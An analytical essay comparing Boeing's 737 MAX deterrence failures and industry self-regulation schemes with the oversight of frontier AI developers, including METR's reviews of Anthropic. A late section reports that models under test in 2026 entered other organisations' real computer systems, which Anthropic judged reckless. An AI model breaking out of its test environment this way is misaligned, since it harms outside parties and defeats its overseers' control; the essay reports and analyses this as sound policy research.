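*A Journey into Boeing's Turbulent Ride* (Sousa, 2025) reports that Boeing's shares reached a record of $440.62 on 1 March 2019, four months after the Lion Air crash. The FAA already expected more crashes unless Boeing repaired MCAS. Investors either did not know how dangerous the aircraft was or expected Boeing to fix it cheaply. Nine days later the second MAX crashed in Ethiopia. Boeing then lost nearly $25 billion in market value, according to RepRisk's *Boeing* (2019), but the fall in its share price came too late to protect anyone on that flight.

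Event studies show that share prices fell after the crashes. Witting (2020) found falls for both manufacturers and airlines. Cioroianu, Corbet and Larkin (2021), in *Guilt through association*, found that the damage spread to airlines that flew only Boeing aircraft and had been counting on the MAX's fuel savings. In principle, an airline that might suffer for Boeing's mistakes has a reason to question Boeing about safety, but Southwest had used its bargaining power to avoid simulator training.

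In *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*, Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025) examined eight events from the first half of 2024, beginning with the door-plug blowout. Nobody died in any of them, but Boeing's shares fell significantly. Shares in its rivals Airbus and Embraer rose, so investors seem to have expected customers to switch. This is the best evidence that investors can punish a manufacturer before people are killed. However, four of the events occurred within eleven days in March, so their effects overlap. The FAA had also limited MAX production that January, and investors may have feared further restrictions, the same difficulty that Rose found with the DC-10.

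### The bill for Boeing, and for a safer design

The Irish Times' *Boeing's safety record causes investors to flee* (2024) puts the cost of the MAX crashes to Boeing at about $20 billion in fines and compensation. Most of this was compensation to airlines and the extra costs of building the MAX during and after the grounding, which Boeing estimated in January 2020 at $18.6 billion. A further $1.1 billion under a 2025 agreement with the Justice Department brings the total to roughly $21 billion. Boeing's loss of market value should not be added, because investors were largely anticipating the same costs. Orders lost to Airbus are an additional cost, but are harder to count.

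Insurers may cover some of the money. Law360's *Boeing Wants Ex-Judge To Be Umpire In Crash Coverage Row* reports that Boeing was in arbitration in 2026 over insurance for the Ethiopian crash. Damages to families are a fairly small part of the total. CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026) describes one of the few claims to reach a jury. If Boeing had paid US$29 million for each of the 346 people who died, it would have paid about $10 billion, but it settled most cases privately.

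The equipment for a safer MCAS would have cost little. Boeing's eventual repair was mainly new software that compares the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors. The larger worry was simulator training, because Boeing had promised Southwest $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required the training. If every airline had demanded the same discount on the roughly 4,800 MAXs the FAA expected to be flying eventually, the discounts would have cost $4.8 billion, less than a quarter of what the crashes cost.

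With hindsight, then, the cheaper design was a terrible bargain. Whether the threat of a $21 billion loss should have deterred Boeing in advance depends on how likely its managers thought a disaster was. To save $4.8 billion, a company interested only in money would accept up to a

4.8 ÷ 21 ≈ 23 percent

chance of losing $21 billion. If the real saving was $200 million, it would accept a chance of just under 1 percent. Boeing's safety analysis had rated the danger far lower than that, so even an enormous penalty would have looked irrelevant.

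### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It filed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day, agreeing to drop the charge if Boeing kept certain promises. Boeing admitted responsibility, paid a $243.6 million fine, put $500 million into a fund for the victims' families and agreed to pay airlines $1.77 billion.

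The department had not consulted the families. In February 2023, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that the department had broken the law on crime victims' rights through a legal error, but that the court had no power to change the agreement. Boeing had formally pleaded not guilty at a hearing the month before, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company*.

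In May 2024, four months after the door-plug accident, the department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to put in place a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because of its process for choosing an outside monitor. In May 2025 the department instead signed a non-prosecution agreement, which meant asking the court to dismiss the charge. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing had to pay or invest $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety improvements, and could choose its own consultant to check its compliance.

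Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, which would then escape further punishment. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families supported the deal, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*. Thirty-one families fought it. Judge O'Connor found their arguments compelling, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, but thought he could not refuse the dismissal under earlier rulings. He granted it on 6 November 2025.

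The appeals court rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026. It held that the 2021 agreement no longer mattered, because Boeing had broken it, and that the department had consulted the families adequately in 2025. It also said it had no jurisdiction to decide whether dropping the case served the public. In its latest ruling, in May, the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Payments from a second, $444.5 million victims' fund began in September (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). Each victim's estate receives an equal share, about $1.3 million.

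The prosecution added little deterrence beyond Boeing's existing losses. Even the full $1.1 billion is about a twentieth of the company's total losses. The Fifth Circuit noted that prosecutors had based the penalty on the largest fine they thought the law allowed, so a more harmful deception would not necessarily have led to a much larger penalty. A trial might have mattered more to other manufacturers, since it would have publicly examined who decided what the FAA should know.

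### Who bore the losses

Individuals at Boeing faced light penalties. Dennis Muilenburg lost his job as chief executive in December 2019 but left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle civil charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission that he had misled investors about the MAX's safety, without admitting or denying them. Mark Forkner, the only employee to stand trial, was acquitted. In 2021 the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit over the directors' supervision of safety. In August 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a similar suit over the problems that led to the door-plug blowout (Law360, *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

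The delay between decisions and losses weakens deterrence further. Boeing had settled on a single sensor and enlarged MCAS by 2016, and most of the losses came between 2019 and 2026. An executive who met the MAX's deadlines could have collected bonuses, sold shares near the record price and retired before the second crash. The shareholders who lost money were those who owned the stock in March 2019, and they could not have known enough about MCAS to object to it.

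The threat of losses probably has some effect. Boeing has strong reasons to avoid crashes, and the low accident rates of its earlier 737s suggest that it usually does. The accidents that deterrence prevents also leave no record. But Boeing's losses on the MAX did not make its factories reliable in time to prevent the door-plug accident, and the people who made the decisions bore little of them. A regulator's refusal to certify an aircraft costs the company much less than $21 billion, but it affects those people while they can still change the design.

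## Experiments and comparisons from other industries

Researchers cannot test aircraft regulation by randomly assigning regulators to manufacturers, because there are only two large manufacturers, an airliner takes years to approve, and dangerous flaws are so rare that an experiment might run for decades without a clear result. Other industries have hundreds of similar sites and failures frequent enough to count, so researchers can change the rules for some sites and compare them with the rest. The results may not apply to aviation, though, because a textile mill, for example, differs from an aircraft factory in many ways.

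### Polluters who chose their own auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. The plant picks and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The written rules appear strict, since the Board can strike off an auditor who files a false report, and an audit firm may not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

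*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants paid about 24,000, so presumably many auditors were skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers and the Board ran a two-year experiment at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges', with 52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half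 and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

Towards the end, the colleges also visited some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know that anyone might check. For airborne particles, those auditors reported 7 percent of readings above the legal limit. The colleges found 59 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 44.3 percent of the colleges' readings broke the limit, and the auditors' reports understated that share by 28.8 percentage points. The auditors therefore hid about

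28.8 ÷ 44.3 ≈ 65 percent

of violations. At the plants with the new rules, the same calculation gives about 14 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. An honest report was riskiest for these plants, since the Board kept its harshest penalties for those far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, the Board had cut off the utilities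 of about one plant in ten.

The result for emissions is less certain than the one for honesty. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They also introduced the changes together, so they could not say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when they began paying for accuracy, which suggests that the payments helped.

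Boeing's ODA unit has some of the weaknesses of the old system in Gujarat, since the company nominates and pays the people who check its work. But a second team can find out whether the first team lied about a chimney's pollution by measuring it again with the same equipment, while no instrument can show whether a safety analysis has overlooked a failure. The experiment is therefore more relevant to factory inspections than to judgements about a new design.

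### Random inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, matched 409 of them with 409 that the agency had not inspected. Each pair shared an industry and region, and when several matches were possible, the researchers chose the one closest in number of employees. All were single-site firms with at least ten workers.

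Levine (2012), in congressional testimony under the same title, explained why the study counted injuries from insurance claims instead of employers' safety logs. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if actual injuries don't. In the claims data, inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries afterwards, and the total cost of their claims fell by 26 percent. The average cost per claim must therefore have fallen too, perhaps because serious injuries fell most. The reductions lasted at least five years.

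The inspections did not appear to hurt the firms. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had failed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others. Estimated effects on payroll and sales were close to zero, although the sales estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8 percent.

Levine compared the method to a clinical trial. The US Department of Labor, in a review of the study, rated the evidence only "moderate", because the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its names and had to build a comparison group themselves. The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that had used a genuine lottery, covering 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the work, selection for inspection reduced serious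 injuries by 3 percent over four years, a result just short of statistical significance. Each inspection that took place cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 injuries. If the effect is real, the government spent

$3,400 ÷ 0.8 = $4,250

for each serious injury it prevented. Inspections probably do make workplaces safer, but by less than the California figures suggest.

Both studies compare government inspection with no inspection, so neither can show whether a company's own inspectors would have done as well. The federal agency runs a voluntary programme for employers with good safety practices, whose members have injury rates far below their industries' averages. Levine warned Congress that the low rates prove little, since a firm needs a low injury rate to join and stay in. Companies that regulate themselves well may simply have been safe already.

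### A voluntary code for chemical makers

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and polls showed that the American public blamed chemical companies in general. In 1989 the American chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt, whatever its safety record.

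The association did not set targets for results. Members had to keep reducing their waste but could decide by how much, and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a company for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the Responsible Care programme with ten years of the emissions reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 sites owned by about 1,500 firms. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each site with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that joined the programme polluted more than comparable firms at the start, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members.

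The evidence does not establish that the programme made its members worse. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, and firms outside the programme cut theirs faster after it began. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to those firms, a benefit that would not show up as an advantage for members. But the data do not support the association's promise that membership would mean better performance.

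King and Lenox think the programme was a smoke screen. Outsiders could not tell members that had done the work from members that had only signed up, so a polluting firm could benefit from the reputation of cleaner ones. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had since modernised the codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that effective schemes use pressure from governments or campaign groups to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often bring in third parties to check compliance.

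### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power is the most favourable example of self-regulation. In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. That December the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an unsafe plant anywhere threatened the whole industry.

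*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) describes how INPO worked about thirty years later. A team of around 20 visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third of the team were permanent staff and the rest were on loan from the industry, but nobody from the inspected company took part. The team spent two weeks at the site and several more on analysis. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it did not have the FAA's difficulty in hiring experts. The companies funded its $99 million budget in proportion to the number of reactors each owned.

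INPO graded every site from 1 (best) to 5, and once a year its president read out the grades to the 26 chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it to the others there. The industry's mutual insurer also charged well-rated sites less. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none had ever tried.

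INPO could also turn to the government. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. INPO failed to persuade the plant's owner to fix them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs. This is close to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

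According to the commission, emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their level in the 1980s. These improvements cannot all be credited to INPO, because the government was also inspecting the same plants and no group of similar American reactors operated without INPO for comparison. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether a body that depends on the industry's money can be impartial. Outsiders cannot easily check, because INPO shares its grades only with the companies and their insurer, though it does tell the government about serious problems at particular plants.

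King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, list conditions that INPO had and Responsible Care lacked. The nuclear industry had far fewer companies, government regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

### Could the nuclear model work for oil?

On 20 April 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In a survey of the crew commissioned by the rig's owner a few weeks earlier, 46 percent said that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions. The commission that investigated the disaster asked whether oil companies could create something like INPO.

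It thought they could, because some of the same conditions applied. The spill had damaged every offshore driller's prospects. The companies could easily afford an inspectorate, and the government could make membership a condition of drilling, since it controls access to the seabed. It also doubted that government inspectors would ever match the industry's expertise.

The differences were large, though. Reactors stay in one place and use a few well-known designs, while drilling rigs move between sites with different geology, and their technology keeps changing. Oil companies are more numerous and varied, and might not want a competitor's engineers looking at their methods. They also worried that cooperating on safety could expose them to antitrust claims. Insurance also gave oil companies less incentive to operate safely, because federal law capped most liability for spill damages at $75 million,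 a tiny fraction of what this spill cost.

The commission insisted that the new body stay separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which writes many of the industry's technical standards but also lobbies against regulation. It wanted self-policing only as a supplement to government regulation. It also recommended a new, independent federal agency for offshore safety, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. *Changing Business as Usual* warns of what can happen without one, using an example from finance. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It abandoned the programme in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to prepare for a fall in house prices.

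### Stockbrokers and repeat offenders

Some people now propose FINRA, the supervised self-regulatory organisation for US securities brokers, as a model for regulating AI. Outsiders can examine its record because it publishes the disciplinary history of every broker. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used these histories to follow about 1.2 million financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted as misconduct mainly regulatory and criminal offences and disputes that ended in the customer's favour, and left out disclosures that did not clearly indicate wrongdoing.

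Seven percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was over 15 percent. About a third of those with a record were repeat offenders, according to the 2019 version of the study. An adviser with a past offence was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit a new one.

Firms did punish misconduct. About half of offenders lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who did found another in the industry within a year. So about

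0.5 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 72 percent

of offenders kept their jobs or soon had new ones as advisers. They tended to move to firms that already employed more people with records and that were less likely to dismiss anyone for a new offence. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary savers, and in counties with many elderly or less educated people.

Anyone can look up a broker's record for free, yet firms that tolerate misconduct have survived alongside firms that do not. This poses a problem for Van Doren's argument that private evidence of safety would let customers protect themselves.

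The study is weaker evidence about FINRA itself. FINRA can expel brokers, so the number of repeat offenders suggests that it could be stricter. But no similar group of brokers works under a purely government regulator. Egan and colleagues found the same patterns among advisers registered with the SEC, a government agency, which suggests that self-regulation is not the cause, but most of those advisers were also registered with FINRA, which weakens the comparison. FINRA also looks worse than a more secretive regulator would, because it collects and publishes the records used to count offenders.

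After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress moved medium-sized investment advisers from SEC to state supervision, a change that came closer to an experiment on who should regulate. *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) found that complaints against these advisers then rose by 30 to 40 percent of their usual rate, relative to advisers who stayed with the SEC. The increase was larger in states whose regulators had fewer resources. The SEC and the state regulators are all government bodies, so a regulator's money and staff can matter even when regulation stays with government.

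### Do the same conditions hold for aircraft and AI?

Three conditions help explain why some of these arrangements worked better than others.

| Arrangement | Who picks and pays the checker | Can government step in? | Does one firm's failure hurt the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | Yes, but it rarely got honest reports | Little sign of it |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, from a central pool | Yes, with better information | Little sign of it |
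| Responsible Care | Nobody outside the firm checks | Not to enforce the code | Yes, through public opinion |
| INPO | The industry as a whole | Yes, it can close a plant | Yes, strongly |
| FINRA | The industry as a whole | Yes, through the SEC | Only partly, since firms with bad records survive |

INPO was tough on Peach Bottom even though the industry funded it. Letting a firm choose or remove its inspector seems to be a greater danger than industry funding. A nuclear company paid its share whatever grade it received, and could not switch to a more lenient institute. Boeing's arrangement is closer to the old system in Gujarat, although the FAA can now reject the people Boeing nominates. If manufacturers paid into a pool and the FAA assigned the engineers, a safety finding would no longer depend on someone whose career Boeing controls. But Gujarat had about 40 audit firms to choose from,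 while few people outside Boeing and Airbus could judge a new flight-control system.

AI developers have even more control over their outside assessors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that developers usually give assessors confidential access under private contracts, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They propose standard terms to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and urge research into other ways of paying auditors. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI and would gain from more demand for audits, but the evidence from Gujarat supports their concern.

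Repeating the measurements would also be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can go out of date within days or weeks as the developer changes the system. They add that the most demanding kind of audit, which could rule out serious deception by the company, is not yet feasible. A pool of independent auditors would remove a reason to be lenient, but it would not by itself let them find what a developer had hidden.

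Aviation easily meets the condition that a government can step in, as the FAA showed when it limited MAX production. But when the FAA approved the MAX, it lacked the information to know that it should act. An inspectorate like INPO, which pays industry salaries and routinely reports serious problems to the government, might have supplied that information. For AI, whether the condition is met depends on each country's law. Where no agency can stop a developer from releasing a model, an industry code would have the same weakness as Responsible Care, however good its rules were.

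Shared danger is the condition that aircraft makers meet least well. A nuclear company had little to gain from another company's accident and good reason to lend that company engineers, but Airbus can win orders when Boeing has safety problems, as investors seem to have expected in 2024. There are also only two large manufacturers, so a chief executive whose company got the worst grade would not face a large group of peers.

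Frontier AI developers fall somewhere between nuclear operators and oil companies. There are only a few of them, and a disaster caused by one company's model could turn the public and governments against them all. But they compete hard, their technology changes quickly, and they keep much of it secret, which makes them more like oil companies. Many customers could also switch to a rival after an accident, so each developer would have a strong reason to police the others only if it expected governments to respond by restricting the whole industry.

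## How AI companies and governments have acted so far

AI developers already have some reason to expect government restrictions. In June 2026 the US government limited access to Anthropic's most capable models, ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Before then, frontier AI developers had set and checked nearly all of their own safety rules. Industry and government therefore both have short track records in AI, and no disaster like the MAX crashes has yet prompted an investigation of their internal documents.

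### Promises the companies wrote

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies committed to publishing safety frameworks. In a framework, a company identifies the severe harms its models might cause, explains how it will test for them, and describes the precautions it will take as the models become more capable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 20 signatories. It compares the Seoul commitments with eight other sets of rules, including state bills and a European code, and finds that the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic require the least. CSIS suggests that companies want flexibility and are not necessarily trying to do less about safety, but a company that did want to do less would also ask for flexibility.

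Outsiders can check some of AI companies' promises against public documents. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments dating from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment.

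These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would score zero. It might have good reason to stay silent, but the public cannot distinguish it from a company that ignored its promise. King and Lenox found the same weakness in the chemical industry's voluntary code.

A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for AI-automated research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Such changes may be improvements, because companies wrote the first versions before anyone had much experience measuring these dangers. But Anthropic didn't need anyone else's agreement to change its thresholds, whereas Boeing needs the FAA's agreement on the rules that a new aircraft must meet.

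In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are repeating the pattern that led to the MAX crashes. Commercial pressure, they say, makes people treat each uneventful release as proof of safety, even when everyone follows the procedures and means well. The companies define, run and enforce the tests that are supposed to restrain them. Barkett and colleagues chose their three historical cases because each ended in a thoroughly investigated disaster, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often this pattern ends badly.

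### What METR found at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's statements about its own risks. One of these risks is that AI will speed up AI research so much that new models improve faster than anyone can learn to control them. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on this risk and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models, but METR thought the survey showed little because of its sample size and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it. In an updated review, METR noted that the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published.

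The possibility of partial automation soon mattered. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses the relevant threshold in its safety framework when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its public report that August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

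Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, which it let METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

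The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent, far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. If the estimate was as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that the true factor exceeded 2 was close to half. Anyone who read only the public sentence would have thought that chance much lower. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Boeing kept its revised assessment of MCAS from the FAA. Anthropic did better by showing METR its doubts, but it left them out of what it told everyone else.

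METR published its own estimate on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or

2.5 × 11 = 27.5 weeks

of one person's work. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models to test for itself. It was therefore checking the company's records, whereas the engineering colleges in Gujarat took the measurements again.

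Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's composite test score, the main estimate was a speedup of 1.9 times. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the main estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

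Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to say where the missing evidence affected its conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it still wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

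Anthropic's reason is believable, since its rivals would probably like to know how it speeds up its research. But a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason. METR's published conclusions contradict the impression Anthropic gave in August, which is the best sign that Anthropic was not suppressing criticism.

METR's terms have also varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed another part of the August report for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In an earlier study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies approved which private evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.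 A developer that grants such access can refuse it next time. Anthropic also looks worse than a company that never gave METR access, just as FINRA looks worse than a regulator that keeps its brokers' records secret.

Anthropic was plainer with investors than it had been with the public in August. In the week of METR's report, Anthropic wrote in its registration document for selling shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra notes. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. METR's report may have prompted the change, but the timing does not prove it. The law on misleading investors may have mattered too, since a company selling shares takes a legal risk if it plays down something they would want to know.

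### A six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had postponed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to make the model's weights more secure and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

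By that measure the delay was expensive. A company with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it in six weeks. The benefit to everyone else is harder to see. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Taking the middle of that range, the postponement is

2.5 ÷ 42 ≈ 6 percent

of the delay itself. The group has a strong view on the subject. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes on its behalf that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, so it was unlikely to find six weeks impressive. The estimate also does not measure what Amodei said the delay was for. Better protection against theft could be worth six weeks even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day.

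Amodei's second promise is that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that it makes him almost "speechless". Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait of this kind would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. This effect is still more than ten times that estimated for the six-week delay, presumably because the wait recurs with each new model.

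Many people at these companies think the problem is having to slow down alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone at once. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. They gave up nothing by agreeing, whereas Anthropic did give something up when it delayed. Its delay is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, that competition rules out restraint. But the delay was short, which the theory also predicts, because a company that slows down alone bears the full loss and removes little of the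 danger.

### When models got out of their tests

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that models they were testing had entered other organisations' real computer systems. OpenAI published a report on a July incident that affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and METR carried out a brief independent investigation of the AI agents' behaviour. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it judged that its models had behaved recklessly. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed incidents.

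These disclosures were more candid than Boeing's conduct over MCAS. But each incident affected someone outside the company who might have noticed and complained, so staying silent would have been risky. The four incidents Anthropic disclosed did not include a separate one that British government testers reported. When a model does something alarming entirely inside its developer's systems, there may be no outside witness. The summer's disclosures are therefore weak evidence of how many such incidents companies keep to themselves.

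### An order without licensing, and a restriction

The US government's early checks on AI models depended on companies' consent. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency.

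In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. White House officials then began considering government review of models before release. The Next Web reports that a draft order would have made companies submit to a 90-day review. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called off the ceremony because he worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology." The change reportedly followed calls from technology executives and from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Stigler would have expected an industry to weaken a rule like this. But Trump had favoured light regulation of AI since the start of his term, so the calls may only have reinforced his existing policy.

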